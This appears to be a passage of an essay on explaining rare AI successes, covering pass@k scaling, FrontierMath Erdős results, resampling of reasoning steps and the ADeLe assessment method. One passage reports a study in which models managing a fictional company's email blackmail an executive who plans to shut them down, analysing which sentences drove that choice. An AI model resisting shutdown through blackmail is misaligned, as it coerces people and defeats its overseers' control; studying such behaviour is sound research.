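Wording matters for at least some models. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate on paraphrased school science questions than on the originals. Most of the answers that changed went from right to wrong, but some went from wrong to right, so an unusual phrasing can produce a success. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports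 that the number of different answers rose steadily as the experimenters added paraphrases, up to five per question.

Neither result shows how much newer models depend on wording. An answer may also change because of ordinary variation between runs, so a researcher has to run each wording several times. And a careless paraphrase may change the problem.

### Measured rates for single inputs

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran models up to 10,000 times per problem. On 128 school mathematics problems from a collection called GSM8K, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct had these input rates:

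| Input rate | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 |
| 10–25% | 10 |
| 25–75% | 29 |
| 75–100% | 84 |

This class is neither split nor even, and it shows that rare successes can go unnoticed when the class rate is high. The model usually solves problems of this kind, so nobody would be surprised to see it solve one of the five hardest, even though it solves that problem in at most a tenth of its runs.

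One of those five problems had a wrong answer in the official key. The model's rare "successes" on it were errors that happened to match the key, and the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's answer in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the tasks in a software set had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail the same solution on another. Some of the variation between runs may therefore come from the grader.

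The number of problems a model eventually solves is another clue to how its input rates vary. The following figures are calculated for three classes that all have an average rate of 4%:

| Class | Expected rate after one success | Inputs solved at least once in 100 runs | In 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 100% | 4% | 4% |
| Beta(0.04, 0.96) | 52% | 19% | 32% |
| Even | 4% | 98% | practically 100% |

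Brown and colleagues gave a very small model, Pythia-160M, 128 harder problems from the MATH collection. On average, it solved 0.27% of them in a single attempt, and it solved 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. If every problem had a 0.27% success rate, the model would have solved practically all of them at least once. If it always solved some problems and never solved the others, the figure would have stayed at 0.27%. The observed 57% again lies well between these two extremes.

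They also found that success often grew roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. This was puzzling, because on a single input the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially. At a success rate of 4%, it halves every 17 attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the spread of success rates across problems. The model solves the easier problems early, and those that remain have lower and lower success rates, so progress slows.

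They prove that if the density of input rates *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), the shortfall, measured as −log(pass@k), shrinks in proportion to *k*^−*b* for large *k*. The converse also holds under mild conditions. In the beta example *b* is 0.04, so every tenfold increase in runs reduces the number of unsolved inputs by only about 9%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law independently.

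Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on Brown's data for Pythia models. Each problem followed an exponential curve, and the average followed a power law. In most of the distributions they examined, even the highest input rates were only around 1% or 10%. In such a class, no input resembles the four in the split class, and every success is rare for its own input.

Success rates too low for the number of runs still look like zero, so Schaeffer and colleagues estimate them by fitting a curve to the rates of all the problems, including the share with no successes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that statisticians don't know the best unbiased estimator for one parameter of the beta version of this curve.

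More recent models have been sampled less thoroughly, but Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the share *s* directly in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran each question 64 times, using GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches and other tools. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with search succeeded in 6.6% of runs and *s* was about 0.30. By the formula above, one success raises the expected rate for that question from 6.6% to about 35%. For GPT-5, the class rate was 44% and *s* was 0.63, so one success raises the expected rate to about 79%.

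These estimates are rough because they come from only 26 questions. Mustahsan and colleagues also counted runs that took longer than two minutes as failures, so slow servers may account for some of the variation. Even so, after GPT-4o succeeded on one of these questions, a rerun was more likely than not to fail, but far more likely to succeed than the class rate would suggest.

Even at temperature 0, the variation described earlier can keep a class from splitting perfectly into inputs that always succeed and inputs that always fail. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs by coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems. At temperature 0, scores based on one run per task had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points, so some tasks must have had success rates strictly between 0 and 1.

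Training experiments also provide evidence that rates belong to individual inputs. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a model solved 60 of 353 hard problems at least once in 32 attempts, and on fresh runs it solved those 60 about 10% of the time. Training it on those 60 by rewarding correct answers raised the rate to 28%, but the model did not improve on the other 293. A worked solution from a stronger "teacher" likewise raised the rate on the problems it covered from 12% to 59% but didn't help with neighbouring problems. According to the paper, some benefit may have spread to problems that the model already solved sometimes.

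A change in the class rate can also hide opposite changes in the rates for individual inputs. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after similar training on 104 banking-support tasks. The average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the measured rate fell on 28 of the tasks.

Their framework also puts numbers on the earlier point that extra runs can't replace extra inputs. If *M* inputs each receive *N* runs, the variance of the estimated class rate is

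```
(variance between inputs) / M  +  (average variance within an input) / (N × M)
```

More runs per task reduce only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which makes the class rate look about three times as precise as it was.

### Successes picked from many attempts

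The step from 4% to 52% assumed that the model attempted the input once, but people often notice a success because somebody made many attempts. If the model attempted an input from the beta example 100 times and succeeded once, the distribution becomes Beta(1.04, 99.96), and the expected rate is about 1%. Someone who sees the successful transcript without knowing about the 99 failures will greatly overestimate the chance of another success.

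As explained earlier, the number of attempts may also be all we need to explain why a series contains a success at all.

Companies that announce AI solutions to open problems in mathematics rarely disclose which problems their models failed to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, and Bloom is a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems. To obtain a proper success rate, they chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and gave five models one attempt at each. Each attempt could take up to 72 hours and cost up to $300. A solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs.

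A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. This score depends on the cost limit the evaluators chose. Astra's prices were not yet public, so its attempts ran with a larger budget than intended, and it also solved problem 1 at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that solution afterwards. With a $405 limit, the same run would have scored 4.4%.

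They also made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. Across all attempts it solved five problems at least once. The last column here leaves out one success for each problem:

| Problem | Solved in | Success in the other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 5 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | 1 of 3 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | 0 of 2 |
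| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | 0 of 2 |

The two problems behind the 3% score look like the solved inputs in a split class. Astra solved them every time, and each of the ten solutions cost less than $300. If its success rate on problem 74 were only one half, five further successes in a row would happen about 3% of the time. The evidence for problem 126 is weaker, since at the same rate three successes in a row would happen one time in eight. The budget and set-up varied between attempts, so these were not strict reruns. In one respect that makes the result more impressive, because Astra succeeded despite the changes.

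It was therefore surprising that Astra could solve problem 74, given how few of the 68 problems it solved, but it was not surprising that a particular run on that problem succeeded. By contrast, Astra's single success on each of problems 548 and 571 may have been improbable even for that problem, though two failures are too few to show how improbable.

The failures are also hard to interpret. Astra made 172 attempts at another 56 problems, about three each, and solved none. If Astra had a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row 73% of the time, so it may be able to solve some of the 56.

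Pooling all the attempts raises the share of solved problems from 3% to 7%, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating 7% as a benchmark score. The number of attempts differed between problems, so the 7% isn't the success rate of any fixed procedure. The cost per solved problem also rose, from roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run (roughly $20,000 in total) to more than $44,000 across all the attempts (over $220,000 in total).

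Other pools also mix different models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an analysis from the time of GPT-5, combined 32 runs of that model with dozens of runs of others and called the result "pass@the-kitchen-sink". Such a pool shows which problems at least one model has solved, but it doesn't give the probability of solving any one of them. Neither does the latest count in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. It includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many of them came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

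### What reruns leave open

Reruns solve part of the reference-class problem. For a fixed model, text, set of settings and grader, the input rate is a definite number regardless of which other inputs an evaluator put in the benchmark, but a class rate depends on that choice. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds on one task 20% of the time and on another 80%. If three quarters of its work is the harder task, its average is 35%. If the two tasks are equally common, the average rises to 50%, although the agent is no better at either.

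The researcher still has to choose the settings, which affect the results. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, the untrained model solved 24% of a set of hard problems at least once in 64 attempts, but 44% when each attempt could run to about 16,000 tokens. Neither figure is the true one, so a researcher explaining a particular success should use the settings of the run in which it happened.

An input rate can also be an average over different kinds of run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies randomness, ambiguous instructions and differences in the agent's plans as sources of inconsistent results. Suppose an instruction has two possible meanings, and the agent always succeeds when it adopts the one the grader expects and always fails when it adopts the other. If it adopts the expected meaning in 4% of runs, the input rate is 4%, but the runs divide as sharply as the inputs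 in the split class. Rerunning the input gives only the average, so the researcher has to examine what the agent did in each run to find the division.

The problem also returns when we ask why an input has its particular success rate. "Astra solves problem 74 nearly every time" may explain the success of one run, but it doesn't explain why Astra solves problem 74 and so few of the others. Problem 74 is a question about graphs, its conjecture is false, and Astra's disproof uses only elementary methods. Each of these facts places it in a different class, and Astra may have a different success rate in each. More runs on problem 74 can't show which class matters, because all three facts stay the same in every run. A researcher needs to test Astra on other problems that share some of these features but not all of them.

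## Which step in a run raised the chance of success

A researcher can find when success became likely during a successful run by estimating the prefix rate, the chance of success given the text so far, at many points in the run. Rerunning the input from the prompt gives only the rate at the start.

### Following the odds through a run

The researcher cuts the finished run after its first sentence, records how often fresh continuations from there succeed, then restores the next sentence and repeats until the text is complete. The results form a curve of the chance of success through the run. The curve below is invented. It follows one of the 60 successful runs with the substitution in the 2,000-run example:

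| Last step kept | Success rate from there | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 4% | |
| Restates the problem | 5% | +1 |
| Writes the substitution | 62% | +57 |
| Makes a sign error | 30% | −32 |
| Corrects the error | 64% | +34 |
| Solves the new equation | 97% | +33 |
| States the answer | 100% | +3 |

The changes add up to 96 points, as they would in any successful run on this problem, because the curve always starts at the input rate and ends at 100%. A lucky guess would also gain 96 points, nearly all of them at the answer itself. We therefore can't learn anything about how the model succeeded from the total rise, but we may learn something from where the curve rises.

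At any point in a run, the success rate is an average over everything the model might write next, so across all runs the next sentence leaves the rate unchanged on average. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among runs that end correctly, the average rate can only rise or stay level. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of writing the substitution as its next sentence, and the success rate is 60% with it and about 1% without it. The average over all runs stays at 4%. But three quarters of the successful runs contain the substitution, so the average over successful runs rises to about 45%.

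Curves for individual runs are less orderly. Bachmann and colleagues computed them for six models on problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, using correct runs on problems that the model did not always solve. Depending on the model, between 36% and 62% of these runs contained a sharp rise, and between 5% and 41% a sharp fall, often because the model tried an approach that did not work. In one run by Qwen2.5-7B, the chance of success rose when the model noticed that the problem was symmetric in *x* and *y*, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. It also rose at a routine calculation, for no obvious reason.

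Sampling error hides small changes. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) drew 50 continuations at each point. When the success rate is near one half, that is only enough to reliably detect changes of about 28 percentage points or more between neighbouring points. Detecting a change of 10 percentage points would take about 392 continuations per point. They therefore fitted each curve with flat stretches separated by jumps, which let them pool the continuations within a stretch. They called a step consequential only if its jump was at least 95% likely to exceed 10 percentage points.

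### Measures of a step's importance

The simplest measure is the change in the table's last column. Du and colleagues call it the *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outcomes:

```
A = Q − V

V = success rate just before the step
Q = success rate just after it
```

A positive advantage means that the step improved the chance of success, and a negative one means that it reduced it.

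Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead measure how much a sentence changes the whole distribution of final answers. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions *P* and *R* is

```
D(P ‖ R) = sum over answers a of  P(a) × log[ P(a) / R(a) ]
```

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To test a sentence *S*, they cut the run just before it and let the model write a replacement *T* and everything after it. They then compare the resulting answers with those from continuations that keep *S*:

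```
resampling importance     = D( answers with any T  ‖  answers with S )

counterfactual importance = D( answers where T differs in meaning from S
                               ‖  answers with S )
```

The second formula leaves out continuations in which the model writes *S* again in similar words. A separate program measures similarity by turning each sentence into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

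The model may also write something different at first and return to the idea a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore define a stricter version:

```
counterfactual++ importance = D( answers where neither T nor any later
                                 sentence resembles S  ‖  answers with S )
```

They also count how many times they have to resample before the idea stays away, and call this number the sentence's resilience.

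All three KL measures ignore which answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and two different steps are possible at the same point:

| | Answers 12 | Answers 15 | Answers 18 | KL divergence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 4% | 90% | 6% | | |
| After "try *x* = 18" | 4% | 6% | 90% | 2.27 | 0 |
| After the substitution | 60% | 36% | 4% | 0.74 | +56 points |

The step that tries *x* = 18 has three times the KL divergence of the substitution step, but it only replaces one wrong answer with another. KL divergence is also positive when a step makes success less likely. It is useful for finding which steps changed the model's answer, but finding which steps raised the chance of success requires the advantage.

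*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports a real example. The task is to find the total surface area of a wooden cube with three square tunnels cut through it that cross at its centre. A small Qwen model gave the correct answer, 72, in two of eight runs. In the other six it gave 84, the result of ignoring the crossing. The experimenters kept the opening of one successful run, in which the model noted that the tunnels cross, and sampled eight continuations. Four gave 72, three gave 78 and one gave 84. By a standard exact test, if the opening had no effect, a drop from six answers of 84 to one would happen only about 2% of the time, and a rise from two correct answers to four about 30% of the time. The opening almost certainly changed the model's answers, but the evidence that it raised the chance of success is weak.

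The advantage has a blind spot of its own. It compares a step with the average continuation, which may contain the same step. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from any point in its working. Computing one part of the expression is necessary, but it has no advantage, because the model would have done it anyway. If π is the probability that the model writes the step at that point, they prove that

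```
Q − (success rate if the model writes anything else)  =  A / (1 − π)
```

Suppose a model writes a lemma in 95% of its runs, succeeds in 40% of the runs that contain it and never succeeds without it. The success rate before the lemma is 38%, so the lemma's advantage is 2 points, but the formula gives 40 points, the difference in success rate between runs with and without the lemma.

For a rare success, this correction is usually small. In the invented curve, the substitution raised the success rate from 5% to 62%, so the model had at most an 8% chance of writing that step. If the chance was 5%, the corrected increase is 60 points instead of 57. Du and colleagues didn't measure the corrected increase, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as different.

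### Which kinds of sentence made a difference

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten problems from the MATH collection, with one correct and one incorrect run per problem. The runs averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 continuations for each sentence. They used another model to sort the sentences by function. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although calculations were the most common type. Results were similar for a smaller Llama model.

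One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests an answer of 20, and the success rate fell over sentences 6 to 12. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the rate rose sharply. The conversion eventually led to the correct answer, which is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits.

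An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, would have missed this sentence, because after sentence 13 the model had planned the calculation but not yet done it. Calculations appear to be the most important sentences under that method, because the model can't answer correctly until it has done them. Resampling lets the model finish its plan, so the plan's measured importance includes the effect of the calculations that follow from it.

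Du and colleagues used a larger set of runs. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each made ten attempts at 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, or 1,800 runs per model. They treated each paragraph as a step, and under 3% of the smallest model's steps were consequential. In that model's correct runs, paragraphs that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were rare, but they were more likely than others to be consequential. In its thinking mode, which produces much longer working, the steps most likely to be consequential were calculations and expressions of doubt.

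Both studies rank reconsidering an approach among the steps most likely to matter, but their results differ on how much calculations matter. The studies used different measures, models and step lengths, so the difference may have several causes.

Macar and colleagues applied the same methods to a decision instead of a mathematics problem. In a fictional scenario, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 runs from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and drew 100 continuations per sentence. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important when measured by ordinary counterfactual importance. Under the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

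### Whether readers can find the important steps

Similar sentences in a run can affect its chance of success differently, so the sentence that seems key to a reader may not be the one that mattered. In one geometry run from *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark left the success rate unchanged, but the second uncovered an earlier sign error and raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%.

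Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could find such steps from the text alone. Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters did poorly without special training. Training them on measured examples helped a lot with incorrect runs, but much less with correct ones. In correct runs on unseen problems from the same benchmarks, 8% to 16% of the steps that the trained models rated in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential. Repeating the measurement with fresh continuations would have scored about 72%, so sampling error explains little of the shortfall.

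People have trouble with a related task, identifying which earlier step in a model's reasoning affected a later one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people 50 questions about how models had solved simple mathematics problems. For each question, participants saw a marked sentence in the working and chose which of four earlier sentences would have changed it if removed. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

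This experiment measured how one sentence affected another, not how it affected success, and the models could reliably solve all the problems. But explaining a rare success by reading the transcript requires a similar skill, judging from the text which sentences had an effect. An explanation such as "it succeeded because it noticed the symmetry" is therefore a hypothesis until somebody resamples the run.

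### Successes on problems the model rarely solves

None of these studies reports separately on successes on inputs with a low success rate. Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and chose ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. Bachmann and colleagues excluded only problems that the model always solved, so their sample probably contains some rare successes by the weaker models, but their figures combine these with all the others. Du and colleagues drew ten runs per problem, so a problem with a 4% success rate had about a one in three chance of contributing even one success. The cube problem is a single case, and the model solved it in two of eight runs, so success on it was not very rare.

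The results may not carry over to rare successes. Du and colleagues found that success was more likely than not from the first step onwards in 24% of runs without thinking mode and 61% of runs with it. This increase accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. In a rare success, the chance of success has to start low and rise, and it is unknown whether it usually rises in one large jump or several smaller ones.

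The cost of finding rare successes is not the obstacle. At a 4% rate, a researcher needs 25 runs on average to obtain one, while drawing 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences takes 14,400. Measuring the low part of the curve is harder. Suppose a problem requires three unusual steps, the model has a 10% chance of taking each one when it is needed, and it always fails if it misses any of them. The curve of a successful run is then:

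| Last step kept | Success rate from there | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.1% | |
| First unusual step | 1% | +0.9 |
| Second unusual step | 10% | +9 |
| Third unusual step | 100% | +90 |

Measured by advantage, the last step gets nearly all the credit, and only that step would pass the 10-point threshold. But each step multiplied the chance of success by ten, and the run would have failed if any one of them had been missing. Also, with only 100 continuations per point, success rates of 0.1% and 1% would often both be measured as zero. For rare successes, researchers should therefore also report the ratio of the success rates before and after a step, and draw many more continuations near the start of the run.

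### What the curve gives each view

For Salmon, a step is a relevant factor if it changes the success rate among runs that share the earlier text. Resampling also exposes factors that only look relevant. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. Runs that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but writing the sentence barely changed the probability of rejection. The preceding text had already determined the decision, so in Salmon's terms it screens off the sentence from the rejection.

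A single curve describes only one text, but Salmon wanted factors that apply to a whole class of runs. Macar and colleagues used a design better suited to this in their job-applicant experiment. For each version of a résumé, they drew 500 runs, resampled once from every sentence, grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the interview rate within each group. The same design would show whether the substitution usually raises the success rate or did so only in one run.

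Hempel's and Mellor's accounts need a point at which success had become probable. In the invented curve, the success rate first passes one half at the substitution and stays above it from the correction onward. But every successful run eventually passes any threshold, because its curve ends at 100%. Bachmann and colleagues found that the rate rose only at the very end in 20% of the correct runs by Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in none by the larger Qwen3-32B. Runs with such a late rise cross the threshold at or near the answer, so an explanation that begins there leaves almost nothing explained. These accounts must therefore also require that success became probable early enough to leave something to explain. Even then, the curve doesn't explain why the model took the improbable step.

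The curve is most useful on Woodward's view, because replacing a sentence and letting the model continue is an intervention. All the continuations begin with the same text and use fresh random draws, so nothing earlier can make a run both more likely to contain the substitution and more likely to succeed by another method. The calculation below relies on this assumption, which counts from separate runs could not support. If continuations succeed 2% of the time without the substitution and 62% of the time with it, the probability that the substitution was necessary for the success is at least 97%.

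Resampling can also help explain why one run with the substitution succeeded and another failed. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed runs by the small model Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and drew 16 continuations from each. In the runs the paper shows, the success rate started high, then fell sharply and stayed low. If run 52's success rate fell this way just after the substitution and run 37's did not, the step where run 52's rate fell is the later difference that Lipton's account requires.

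### Where resampling can mislead

The model may replace a removed sentence with an equivalent one. If it would have reached the same idea two sentences later anyway, the sentence that introduced the idea made little difference, although the idea itself may have been essential. Macar and colleagues found that statements about survival usually disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, while important planning statements were much harder to remove. An explanation should therefore make clear whether it is about a particular sentence or the idea in it.

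The stricter measure addresses the idea, but it keeps only continuations in which the idea never returns, so it selects them partly by what happened later. These continuations may be unusually short, for instance, or have gone wrong for some other reason. They may also be scarce, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that even their simpler measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten usable continuations.

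A success may also come from many small gains. Macar and colleagues found a gradual build-up of this kind in wrong answers. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured an incorrect option, and chose 40 runs in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each run into a prompt without the hint and resampled the rest. The more of the run they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any sentence. If a rare success builds up like this, no single step explains it, though a longer stretch of the run still might.

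Methods that look for jumps can mistake a gradual rise for a sudden one. When Du and colleagues simulated a steady rise over ten steps, their procedure attributed all of it to a single step 67% of the time. They estimate that only a small minority of real curves rise this way, but the share was higher in thinking mode.

Finally, researchers sometimes insert or delete text by hand instead of letting the model write a replacement. In the blackmail scenario, sentences of doubt that were handwritten or copied from other runs hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Similar sentences that the model wrote itself at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. A small effect may therefore show only that the edit didn't fit the text around it.

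Inserting text that the model didn't write may work better in mathematics. On MATH problems, handwritten sentences had no effect on the text that followed 9% of the time, compared with 32% for the model's own replacements, although the replacements had a slightly larger effect on average. Bachmann and colleagues found that the first 20% of a stronger model's working could help a weaker model solve problems it had previously failed.

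The form of the inserted text still makes a difference. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) cut successful runs on arithmetic problems just before and just after the first operator of the answer, such as a plus sign. At one stage of training, the model went on to succeed 62% of the time from the first cut and 99.9% of the time from the second. This jump seems to depend on the plan that the preceding text already contained. In a separate test at an earlier stage, the model succeeded only 1.7% of the time when given just the numbers and the first operator as a bare label, compared with 99.8% when given a successful passage of ordinary working.

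## What a behavioural explanation must show

Resampling can find the step where a run began to go well, but it doesn't show why the model was able to take that step. People often explain this by citing an ability, such as being good at logical reasoning. That is a behavioural explanation, one based on inputs, outputs, task demands and measured abilities, without looking inside the model.

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is a method for making behavioural explanations precise. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use it to rate questions' demands and models' abilities on the same scales.

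### How ADeLe measures demands and abilities

Each question receives a level from 0 to "5 or above" on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or websites, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, in a well-known psychology test, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

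As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, so about one person in 1,000 can answer a level 4 question. The Sally question doesn't fit this rule, because most schoolchildren can answer it. Zhou and colleagues leave properly calibrating the levels to future work.

OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the levels, following written descriptions with three examples for each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 questions. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

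The full collection has 16,108 questions, called instances, from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. The researchers ran 15 models on it, all of them now old. The OpenAI models include GPT-4o (May 2024) and o1 (December 2024, on its low reasoning setting). The others come from Meta's Llama 3 family and a set of small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

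To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers select the questions that have no higher level on any other scale. They calculate the share of these questions that the model solves at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the questions used to estimate it. Adding many more copies of the level 5 questions would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Ability therefore depends less on the evaluator's choice of questions than a class rate does. But a model with an ability of 4.3 should still solve some level 5 questions, especially on scales where the curve is nearly flat, such as knowledge of social science.

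### How well the assessor predicts success

ADeLe uses a separate assessor for each AI model to predict that model's success rate on a question. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are the question's 18 levels and an "unguessability" score, the percentage chance that a naive guess would be wrong. A question with four equally plausible options scores 75.

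Zhou and colleagues test two properties of the predictions. *Discrimination* is how well they separate successes from failures. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Calibration* is how well the predicted rates match the observed ones. The researchers sort the predictions into ten bands and compute the expected calibration error:

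```
ECE = sum over bands of
      (share of questions in the band)
      × |average predicted rate − actual success rate|
```

They compare the assessor with a Llama model that they trained to predict success directly from a question's text. The averages below, which give more weight to more accurate models, come from a preprint of the same work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*:

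| Questions tested | ADeLe assessor: AUROC | ECE | Trained Llama: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.840 | 0.043 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.788 | 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.037 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

The *Nature* article reports the same results for the ADeLe assessor, rounded to 0.84, 0.81 and 0.75 for discrimination and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 for calibration. On familiar tasks, the two methods separate successes from failures equally well, but ADeLe is better calibrated. On new material, ADeLe does better on both measures.

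The averages combine models with different scores. On new benchmarks, AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o but 0.710 for o1, the most accurate model. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. This figure may come from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which isn't an accuracy and applies to familiar tasks.

### When the model succeeds against the prediction

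The preprint illustrates the method with a model that has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0):

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Ability minus demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Zhou and colleagues predict that the model will fail, and explain the failure by saying that its second ability is too low. They add that one can ask what would happen if that ability were higher or the demand lower.

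This is a good form for an explanation of failure because it shows that the failure was probable, as Hempel required, and identifies something that would have changed the result, as Woodward required. But the claim about what would have changed the result needs its own evidence, because questions that differ in one demand usually differ in others too. In the ADeLe collection, for example, questions that demand more abstraction usually also demand more logical reasoning. A stronger test would be to rewrite a question so that only one demand is lowered.

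Suppose the model answers the question correctly. To quantify how surprising this is, suppose also that each level above the model's ability divides the odds of success by five. The odds are even at level 2, one to five at level 3 and one to 25 at level 4, so the success rate at level 4 is about 4%.

The comparison that explained the failure can't explain the success, because a shortfall of two levels is a reason to expect failure. The third ability is well above what the question demands, but that would also be true if the model had failed. In Humphreys's terms, the model succeeded *despite* its second ability. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the ability profile as a way "to explain why a model fails and to predict whether it will succeed", but the profile neither explains nor predicts a rare success.

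It may still suggest where to look for an explanation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*) discusses *compensatory* abilities in its supplement, where one ability can make up for a lack of another. For example, a person who can't see a face clearly may recognise the voice instead. Similarly, the model's strong third ability may have given it another way to reach the answer. If so, the model should also succeed on similar questions that allow the same alternative and fail on those that don't.

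### Why good calibration doesn't explain the exception

Suppose an assessor predicts a 4% chance of success on each of 1,000 questions, and the model solves 40 of them. The assessor is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its prediction was the same for the 40 successes and the 960 failures, so it can't explain why the model solved some questions and not others.

A predictor can be well calibrated without distinguishing between questions. If it assigns every question a probability of success equal to the model's average accuracy, its predictions will be right on average for similar questions, but its AUROC will be 0.5.

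If an assessor is well calibrated, a model will sometimes succeed on questions where the assessor gives it a low chance. According to the charts in the supplement, GPT-4o had a predicted success rate below 20% on 1,453 familiar-task questions. If the typical prediction in each band is its midpoint, GPT-4o should have solved about 170 of them. A much lower number would have counted against the assessor. Only 173 questions had predictions that low for o1, the strongest model, so the collection contains few questions on which o1's success would be surprising.

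Good average calibration doesn't guarantee that a particular low prediction is accurate. On new benchmarks, the average calibration error was 3.7 percentage points, nearly as large as a 4% success rate. The error in the lowest band of predictions could be smaller or larger. Before calling a success rare, a researcher should check how often the model succeeds on questions with similarly low predictions.

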